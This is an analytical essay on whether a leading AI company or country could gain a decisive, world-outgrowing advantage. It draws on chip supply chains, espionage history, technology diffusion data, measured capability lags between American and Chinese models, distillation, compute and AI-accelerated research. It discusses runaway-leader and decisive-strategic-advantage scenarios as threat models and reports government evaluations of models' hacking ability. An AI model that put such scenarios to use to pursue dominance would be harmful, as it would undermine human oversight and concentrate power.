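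One trillion dollars was only about 1% of the world's yearly output. Chip sales in 2019 were a little over $400 billion, so the higher prices would have cost another $140 billion to $270 billion a year. The United States, China or Europe could each pay its share if it thought its safety depended on it.

Knowledge is harder to buy than chip plants. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. It built its first prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with the technology came out in 2019. The $1 trillion estimate covers new plants but not the years a region might need to learn what ASML knows.

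China has been trying to build its own advanced chip industry. The United States has restricted its access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools since 2022, and China has never been able to buy one of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC instead used older machines several times on the same layer of a chip, and in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a fairly advanced processor made this way. The extra steps raise costs and ruin more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely.

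The expense has not deterred China, and skilled people have carried some of the knowledge there. Even on the government's timetable, though, China would first make chips this way about nine years after its competitors did. In most industries, a follower could tolerate that delay. But if AI progress became very fast in the meantime, the controls could determine who led even if China still learned to make the chips.

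### How soon companies copy one another

Companies find out about each other's work quickly, but copying it takes time and money. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products from American makers of chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, copying a product legally cost 65% as much as developing it and took 70% as long. Patents did little to prevent copying. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically raised the cost of copying by only 11%.

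Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the inventor had spent. For one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the inventor had practical experience that no patent or finished product revealed.

In a survey of 100 American firms published in 1985, Mansfield found that rivals usually learned of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

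Suppose a product takes five years to develop and copying takes 70% as long, or three and a half years. A rival that starts a year after the launch, once it knows how the product works, will finish four and a half years behind the inventor. A rival that starts as soon as it hears of the project, 15 months after work began, might finish three months before the inventor. It would probably take longer than that, because it would have to solve more of the problems by itself. Even so, hearing about a project early can help a rival more than getting the complete design late.

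Technology also takes time to come into wide use after people learn how it works. In coal mining, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms to adopt an important new technique. Firms that spent more on their own research were quicker to take up other people's inventions. Countries showed the same pattern, and Mansfield concluded that much of the value of research comes from being able to respond to rivals. A follower may therefore save less money by copying than it hopes, and a rival without good researchers gains less from stealing a leader's plans.

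Large firms also spread technology on purpose. In the 1960s, only 27% of the technologies that American multinationals passed to their subsidiaries in other rich countries were less than five years old. In the period from 1969 to 1978, the share was 75%. The parent companies still controlled the subsidiaries, but the foreign workers and engineers there could take what they had learned to other firms.

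Most of these findings come from asking firms about ordinary products. For 14 of the 48 products, nobody had yet made a copy, so the inventors had to estimate how much copying would cost. A company with a discovery that could make it dominant would guard it more carefully than a detergent maker would, but its rivals would also try harder to learn it.

### Bans, smugglers and spies

Governments have tried to keep technology at home for much longer than companies have. In an earlier version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) recount a story in which two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China in the sixth century, probably inside bamboo canes. The Byzantine Empire then made its own silk, ending China's monopoly. Such a monopoly could last for centuries when few people travelled and the secret depended on a living thing that was hard to carry.

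Britain had less success keeping its technology from spreading during the industrial revolution. In 1718 it banned skilled workers from leaving to work abroad, and it later banned the export of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to the United States in 1789. The following year, a mill in Rhode Island was running with his machines. Glitz and Meyersson note that American agents were travelling around Britain at the time, looking for machines and people who could run them. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the one on machinery in 1843.

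Slater's mill is evidence that a technology is hard to confine when thousands of workers understand it and some of them can earn more elsewhere, though the mill did not make America Britain's equal. A single AI project would have less trouble confining its technology than a state or a bloc would, because it would have far fewer people to watch.

East Germany provides the best measurements of what spying can achieve. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, responded by recruiting engineers and scientists in the West. A database of 189,725 items that its foreign informants sent between 1970 and 1989 survived the fall of the Berlin Wall, largely by luck.

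Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords attached to each item to match it to one or more of 16 industries. They then checked whether industries that received more stolen information narrowed their productivity gap (in output for given amounts of labour and capital) with West Germany over the next three years. The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway, so they ran two more tests. One used only the information that could be expected from informants already active in 1970, and the other looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. The benefit looked at least as large in both tests. The stolen information had no clear effect on the gaps between West Germany and 18 other countries, which suggests the method was not simply picking up changes in West Germany.

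They estimated that without spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Their estimate in the 2017 version was about 6%, so the exact figure is uncertain. In that version's data, East German productivity in 1989 was about 35% of the West German level, and a 13.3% fall would have lowered it to about 30%. One of the most thorough spying campaigns on record therefore raised East German productivity noticeably but closed little of the gap with West Germany.

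The effect was larger in computers and electronics, which the Stasi targeted most. West German productivity in that industry was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The earlier version estimates that it would have been about 6.6 times without spying. East Germany still fell further behind in the fastest-changing field, despite stealing thousands of documents.

Spying helped most where East Germany's productivity was already close to West Germany's. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gaps, the same amount of information had an estimated benefit twelve times as large as in the quarter with the biggest gaps, where the benefit could have been zero. Most of the benefit also came from a few items. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it graded as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect. The grades are not entirely reliable, because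 items the Stasi considered poor also seem to have helped more than average ones.

East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. They saved money by doing less research of their own, which may have left them less able to use the next secrets that arrived. The spying was still worth far more than it cost. Glitz and Meyersson put its benefits in 1988 at about 4.6 billion euros in today's currency, while the whole foreign intelligence service reportedly had an operating budget of some tens of millions of marks. Even if the estimate of the benefits were ten times too high, a follower would have good reason to keep stealing, so a leader could not expect it to stop.

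### Late adopters and light users

Countries have taken much longer than firms to adopt new technology. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster, which by itself should have helped poor countries catch up.

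They mostly were not, and Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, offer an explanation that separates how long a technology takes to arrive from how much a country uses it afterwards. When the number of telephone lines relative to national income is plotted over time, the curves for different countries have nearly the same shape. A curve further to the right means telephones arrived later, and a lower one means the country has fewer lines for its income, however long ago the first one arrived.

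They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that poor countries' delays in adopting them had shrunk towards those of rich countries. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used a technology was larger for recent inventions than for those of two hundred years ago. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri built a growth model in which countries differed only in how late they got new technologies and how much they used them, as measured in the historical data. In the model, the income gap grew by a factor of 2.9, about three-quarters of the actual increase. The late arrival of technology explains a large part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and lower use of it explains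 the divergence in the twentieth.

The study's definition of "Western" makes the divergence look somewhat more inevitable than it was. It includes Japan, which was poor in 1820 and got rich by adopting foreign technology. Counting Japan as Western hides one of the best examples of a country catching up. The study also doesn't try to explain why technology use diverged, so the cause could be bad government, scarce capital, poor schools or something else.

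*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that countries converged in their use of any one technology by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies invented since 1925 as for older ones. But new inventions kept opening new gaps, and the same countries tended to be behind each time. In the earlier growth example with economies of 60 and 40, imitation had to close about 8% of the gap each year to stop it from growing. The historical average is about half of that, although the two rates measure slightly different things.

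In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones and renewable energy. The average delay fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000. The difference in use also seems to be narrowing for the newest group. This is encouraging for AI, which reaches users over the internet. But these technologies are young, and many are things people buy for themselves, such as mobile phones, which need much less outside support than an automated factory does.

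### A second divergence

In 1800 income per head was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali. It is now about 25 times as high, even though Mali has electricity, vaccines and mobile phones. In a 2026 post on the blog ChatGDP, a grantmaker who works on growth in poor countries argues that AI could cause a similar divergence much faster.

The argument is mostly about costs. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to run might replace a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, saving the employer $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker might cost $2,000, so the same robot would lose the employer $48,000. Poor countries also pay more to borrow, have less reliable electricity, and do more farming and mining, which AI is likely to automate later than office work.

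If the cost of using machines falls steadily, the delay before automation pays is

delay = *h* × log₂ *r*

where *h* is the time machines take to halve in cost, and *r* is how much worse the ratio of machine costs to wages is in the poor country. If costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times worse, the delay is about ten years.

In the post's central scenario, rich economies automate fully over 15 years and then grow by 18% a year, while poor countries follow ten years behind. After 25 years, incomes in poor countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. This result follows largely from the assumptions, because ten years of 18% growth multiplies income by about five. Many economists expect AI to add only a fraction of a percentage point to growth. If they are right, a ten-year delay would hardly matter.

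Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that the model assumes followers go through the same changes as the leader, only later, even though many countries have still not completed earlier industrial revolutions. Those that did catch up usually began with low wages, sold simple manufactured goods abroad and invested what they earned. If AI does that work more cheaply, other countries may not be able to catch up the same way. The post concedes that assuming a constant delay is probably too optimistic for some countries. Andersen's objection is especially troubling because the main evidence that followers can recover from a long delay is that some countries have done so in the past.

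The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, also asks whether AI will make countries diverge as industrialization once did. It aims to keep the United States ahead, partly by exporting American technology. Those exports may well enrich American companies and make other countries dependent on them, but they also give those countries the technology. Forethought thinks a country would have to do nearly the opposite to outgrow the rest.

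### Why no country took everything

Britain was the first country to industrialize, and the eightfold rise in its share of world output is the best precedent for a runaway leader. But that share peaked at only about 9% around 1870, according to the widely used estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison. Other countries had begun to copy Britain long before then. American output overtook Britain's in the 1870s, and German output did so early in the twentieth century.

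Slow growth also limited how far leaders could pull ahead. If a follower is *n* years behind a leader that grows at a rate *g*, the leader's income is (1 + *g*)^*n* times the follower's. At 2% a year, a typical rate for leading economies since 1870, a 42-year delay leaves the leader only 2.3 times as rich. At 18% a year, even a 15-year delay, the recent average delay for new technologies, would leave the leader twelve times as rich. Followers could be no more than five years behind if the gap were to stay at 2.3. The historical record is therefore reassuring about AI only if copying speeds up about as much as growth does.

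The countries that kept up with Britain had engineers, capital and contact with people who knew the new methods. Information alone did little. Japan's rulers heard about Western inventions from the Dutch for generations but hardly used them. From the 1870s the government sent missions abroad and brought in foreign experts, and within a few decades Japan was a great power. Many countries without those advantages lost their independence to European empires. Power still remained divided among a handful of states near the technological frontier, and that was enough to prevent a singleton. Germany, for example, could resist Britain even though places like Mali had not caught up.

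The West during the Cold War is the closest historical example of a bloc that outgrew its rivals. It probably produced more than half of the world's output, restricted sales of advanced technology for forty years, and extended its lead in electronics despite its rivals' spying. Communist rule in Europe then collapsed, but the bloc's members remained independent of one another and Russia kept its nuclear weapons. China grew faster than any member of the bloc after it opened to trade. To become more dominant, the West would have had to keep restricting technology sales after its main enemy was gone, which its own exporters did not want.

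The United States came closest to a decisive strategic advantage between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. It kept the secret even from Britain, whose scientists had worked on the project, so Britain had to build its own bomb, which it did by 1952. The first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that spies had supplied. The spies probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and train people to run them.

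The four-year American monopoly on atomic bombs was too short to secure lasting dominance, at least for a government unwilling to start another world war. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. In 1946 the American government offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it wanted inspections to begin before it gave up its own bombs, and the Soviet Union refused. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted, but President Truman never seriously did so.

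An atomic bomb also did nothing to speed up the next one. It did not make the American economy grow faster or American scientists think better, so the Soviet Union faced a lead of about the same size every year until it caught up. A lead in AI could grow if the AI improved the leader's research and industry, and a rival that took four years to copy the first system might find that the leader had since built something much stronger.

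## Observations of the AI industry: how fast rivals catch up

Outsiders can measure a lead in AI more closely than they could a lead in cotton or atomic bombs, because companies sell access to their models and anyone can test them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level. The best Chinese models were about four to six months behind them on public tests, and probably further behind on harder work. Chinese companies also make most of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. China's lag has not changed much since 2023, even though its companies have far less computing power.

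### The size of the lag

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its o1 reasoning models. Older kinds of model improved by only 6 points a year.

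The table shows the score of each company's top-scoring model as of mid-August 2026. The last column gives the time between that model's release and the release of the first model to score at least as high.

| Company | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
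| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

GPT-5.5 Pro came out before Claude Fable 5 and held the record at the time, so both have a lag of zero. Each score is uncertain by two or three points either way, so the order of the last six companies means little. Still, Kimi K3 did about as well as the best models from Google, xAI and Meta, so the American lead over China was held by only two companies. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, whose Flash models are its smaller and cheaper ones.

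Leads between companies have been short. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and its competitors took between six weeks and seven months to match each one, with a median of three and a half months. Google took the record in March and November 2025, but OpenAI won it back after 16 and 23 days respectively. GPT-4 had kept the record for nearly a year from March 2023. In Forethought's scenario of a company that outgrows the world, the company has nine months before a rival matches its AI, which is longer than any company has had since GPT-4.

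Chinese companies have taken longer to catch up. Epoch AI found that every record-setting model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
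| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

Press reports in 2026 suggested much bigger swings. In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) reported that Chinese models were losing ground, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. In October, Park Jong-jin (2026), in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the best American model on another index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a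 gap of up to nine months.

All of these fit within the range of the past two years. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* plausibly explains the swings as cycles. A leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it. The measured gap will therefore be wide just after a jump and narrow just after a good Chinese release.

### How evaluators measure a lag

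To compare models that have taken different tests, evaluators borrow a method from school examinations. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) assumes that each model has a level of ability *c* and each question a level of difficulty *d*. The chance that the model answers correctly is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *c*)/400))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. An advantage of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the chance of success from 50% to 91%. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for an older American model with about the same ability as the new Chinese one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a similar calculation.

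By this method, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so it was six months behind. On Epoch's scores the lag was almost seven months. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and put the same model only 3.4 months behind, so the choice of tests can halve the measured lag. The two more careful evaluators agree closely on DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April. CAISI put it about eight months behind, and Epoch's scores imply eight and a half.

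The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, compared with an average of three months between 2023 and late 2025. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it did better in at least 5% of the recalculations. This lenient rule shortens the lag, which would be six months if the open model's best estimate also had to be higher. The average gap was 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year.

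Percentages describe the gap poorly, because a difference that looks small can take months to close. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's figure of 2.7% for the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Kimi K3's score in the first table is about 3% lower than Claude Fable 5's, and Moonshot would need more than four months at the usual pace to make that up.

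### Why the real gap may be larger

Many benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate good models from better ones. If one model answers 95% of a test's questions correctly, a model with ten times the odds of success will answer 99.5% correctly. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a practice paper for a school mathematics competition. On a test of graduate-level science, they scored 91.4% and 95.5%.

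The difference was much larger on CAISI's own unpublished test, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train a model on the questions in a published test, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

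Developers also choose which results to publish. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were at most two months old. But CAISI found it significantly worse at software than Opus 4.6, which was four months old. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, while Epoch put Kimi K3 almost four points behind.

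A follower can also be nearly level with the leaders in general but far behind in one important skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British and American governments in which models tried to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. Attack and defence between AI projects would depend much more on this kind of skill than on school mathematics.

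Even in hacking, the lag was moderate when measured in months. UK AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October. Hacking ability rose so fast in the spring of 2026 that one model could succeed 20 times where another half a year behind it never did.

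### How knowledge reaches followers

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how AI companies stay close to the leaders with a tenth of their computing power. The oldest way is to use published research. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leaders read the same papers and can copy good ideas from open models just as easily.

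Skilled people also move in both directions, taking their knowledge with them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The flow to the United States may be weakening. The Next Web (2026) cites Stanford's finding that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, with most of the drop in the last year.

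Meta's case is the closest thing to an experiment on whether hiring helps a company catch up. In April 2025 its best model was nearly 12 points behind the record. Meta then hired many researchers, some of them from competitors, and was 6 points behind by April 2026 and 7 points behind in August. The new researchers helped narrow the gap but didn't close it. Hiring can't explain all of the improvement, because Meta also has far more computing power than most companies.

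Knowing that something is possible helps rivals catch up, and a leader can't easily hide that a product works while selling it, even if it keeps its methods secret. After OpenAI announced o1, several companies focused on reasoning models and built their own within months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took a tenth of the computing power that o1 did.

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can build on the model, and countries with no AI developer of their own can run it on their own machines. But developers can choose to stop releasing weights. Meta, once the best-known champion of open models, has moved towards keeping its best models closed, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same.

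Theft could in principle cut a lag to zero, because a thief with a copy of the weights would not need to train a model. No theft of a leading company's closed weights is publicly known. The known cases involve supporting technology. In early 2026, for example, an American jury convicted the engineer Linwei Ding for taking files on AI chips and data centres from Google while he was working with Chinese start-ups. At the usual pace of progress, a stolen model would be 7 points behind after six months, and the thief would still lack the people and methods that produced it.

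### How much distillation explains

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers commonly use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Using it on a competitor's model is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly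 defended distillation as standard practice in talks in July.

Each side has an obvious interest in its answer. Epoch AI, which has no such stake, guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for several times less computing power, but not for the whole tenfold gap. Measured in doublings, a factor of three would cover about half of that gap (1.6 of 3.3 doublings), and a factor of five would cover 70%. So distillation could be the largest single cause even if good engineering explains much of the gap.

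Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a copy of nearly the same size scored 62% on the graduate science test, compared with R1's 71.5%. The smallest copy scored 34%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A follower can learn only from the answers it receives, so this would make sense if the American companies' safeguards block most answers about hacking.

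A follower that relies on distillation also can't overtake the model it learns from, and it has to wait until that model is on sale. It must then collect the outputs and train, which might take three months for a large model. This may be why the Chinese lag has never fallen below four months. American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking customers who distill their models, as Ahmed reports they have begun to do.

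### Computing power

Computing power limits how many ideas a company can test. AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments and a smaller part on a model's final training run. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), two Chinese companies that copy a lot, which suggests that copying doesn't spare a follower most of the work. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as those two combined.

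The hardware gap between the United States and China may be widening. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American export controls are partly responsible, since they keep the best chips out of China while its own chip industry catches up. Chinese companies can rent computers abroad or buy smuggled chips, but probably not enough to close the gap. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said in 2026 that the gap in AI may be growing.

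No single company has most of the computing power. According to Epoch AI figures quoted by PodRocket, Google has about 25%, Meta and OpenAI 11% each, and Anthropic 6%. Anthropic had the highest score in August with about a quarter of Google's share, so a fourfold advantage in computing power doesn't guarantee the highest score. A tenfold advantage seems harder to overcome. A government could combine these companies' machines into one project with around half of the total, which would make a state the candidate for dominance.

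### Models that nobody can buy

Tests of public models don't cover what a company keeps private. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public. For those two months, competitors couldn't buy Mythos Preview's outputs, and Epoch's index showed Anthropic further behind OpenAI than it was.

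The restriction didn't give Anthropic a monopoly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and UK AISI found that both models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks (57% against 41%) but only slightly better at rewriting software (80% against 78%). A company can keep its model from followers that depend on distillation, but it can do little about a rival that makes the same discoveries itself.

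A striking example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. OpenAI released a refutation by its AI on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

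Anthropic's model therefore had the main idea ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so it can't have learned the idea from there. An earlier leak is possible, but there is no evidence of one. The simpler explanation is that two companies with similar methods, staff and hardware had reached about the same level at about the same time, on a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. That is good evidence against a runaway project among the leaders, but it doesn't show whether the followers could have solved the problem too. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, but they were working from a proof they could already read.

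### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The most serious threat to the followers is that leaders could use their best AI to build the next one sooner. The evidence on this from late 2026 is mixed. The independent evaluator METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

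Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up of its own even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in November, The News International reported, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements are compatible if AI's help has merely offset the growing difficulty of the work, or if it became important only in the last few weeks. He may also have been using the term loosely.

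Public scores offer a rough check. If Anthropic had doubled its pace for a year while OpenAI kept to 14 points a year, Anthropic would now be 14 points ahead. But in November the companies' newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index. The top score also hadn't started rising faster by August, when it was two points below its trend. So OpenAI has probably accelerated as well, or the acceleration is too recent or too specialized to show in the index. Epoch found that Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than Astra on hand-graded tasks from the work of Epoch's own staff, so models that tie on benchmarks can still differ in ability.

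### The same lag at a faster pace

A fixed lag in months corresponds to a fixed gap in capability only while the pace of progress stays constant. If a leader improves by 14 points a year, a follower that is always six months behind trails by 7 points, about the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

Now suppose the leader's pace doubles to 28 points a year and the follower still reaches each level six months after the leader. Three months later, the leader has gained 7 points. The follower is still repeating the leader's slower progress from before the change and has gained only 3.5, so the gap is 10.5 points. After six months the gap is 14 points, twice what it was before the change, and it stays there even though the follower is still only six months behind.

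| Leader's pace (points a year) | Gap with a six-month lag | Lag that would keep the gap at 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 points | 6 months |
| 28 | 14 points | 3 months |
| 56 | 28 points | 6 or 7 weeks |
| 140 | 70 points | 18 days |

A gap of 70 points would be larger than the gap between Meta's smallest original LLaMA model, from February 2023, and Claude Fable 5. Kokotajlo was thinking of this kind of effect when he suggested that a lead of a few months might one day matter as much as a lead of decades did during the industrial revolution. If progress ever becomes that fast, the current Chinese lag of four to nine months would be long enough to matter that much.

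Whether the lag would shrink depends on what causes it. A follower with good AI of its own should need less time to work out how a new model does something. But training time depends on chips, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can't shorten it as much as the leader can. With progress at 28 points a year, a follower that took three months to train a model would be 7 points behind even if it started the day the leader's new model appeared. A rival with similar hardware and its own research wouldn't have to wait for the leader's release, so faster progress threatens Chinese and open-weight developers more than the other leading American companies.

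## Theory and experiments on economies of many AI agents

Several companies now have AI of nearly equal ability, and each can run a huge number of copies. An economy of AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own, could therefore start with many participants, but that number might shrink. AI makes it cheaper for separate firms to deal with one another, which favours many small firms, but it also makes large organizations cheaper to run, which favours a few giants. Theory does not settle which effect is stronger. In experiments, agents have mostly been bad at working together in large groups, and no trial described here ran long enough to show whether a market of agents would stay divided.

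### Agents and owners

AI agents count as separate actors only if they have independent owners, so a million agents that all serve one company count as one actor.

Legal ownership can also be a misleading guide to who holds power. Suppose a million small businesses each have their own agent, but only three companies supply the models behind them. A supplier could raise its price, cut a business off or change how its agent behaves. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) warns in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that a business might find it hard to prove that a supplier had handicapped its agent. Unless businesses can easily switch suppliers, the three companies hold most of the power.

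### Pictures of a plural economy

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy of "ems", software copies of human brains that do nearly all the work. Because anyone can copy a good worker cheaply, the number of ems grows until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. Most ems are copies of a few hundred very productive people. Copies of the same person form a clan whose members trust one another, and clans and firms compete in a few dense cities. Hanson guessed that this economy might double every month or so.

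The book mostly assumes competition and works out what would follow from it, so it is weak evidence that competition would last. Its clans also show how quickly the number of competitors can shrink. Trillions of workers might belong to a few hundred clans, and only a handful of clans might compete in a given profession.

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different picture, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. In his view, very advanced AI would take the form of many services, each doing a limited task with a given amount of time and resources. Developing a new service is also a task, so services could automate AI research too. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, though no single system would have all the abilities or pursue its own goals across the whole economy.

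Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have different skills and hire one another. For example, four agents might produce a financial report that none of them could write alone, with the first asking the second to find company filings, the third to extract the figures and the fourth to analyse them.

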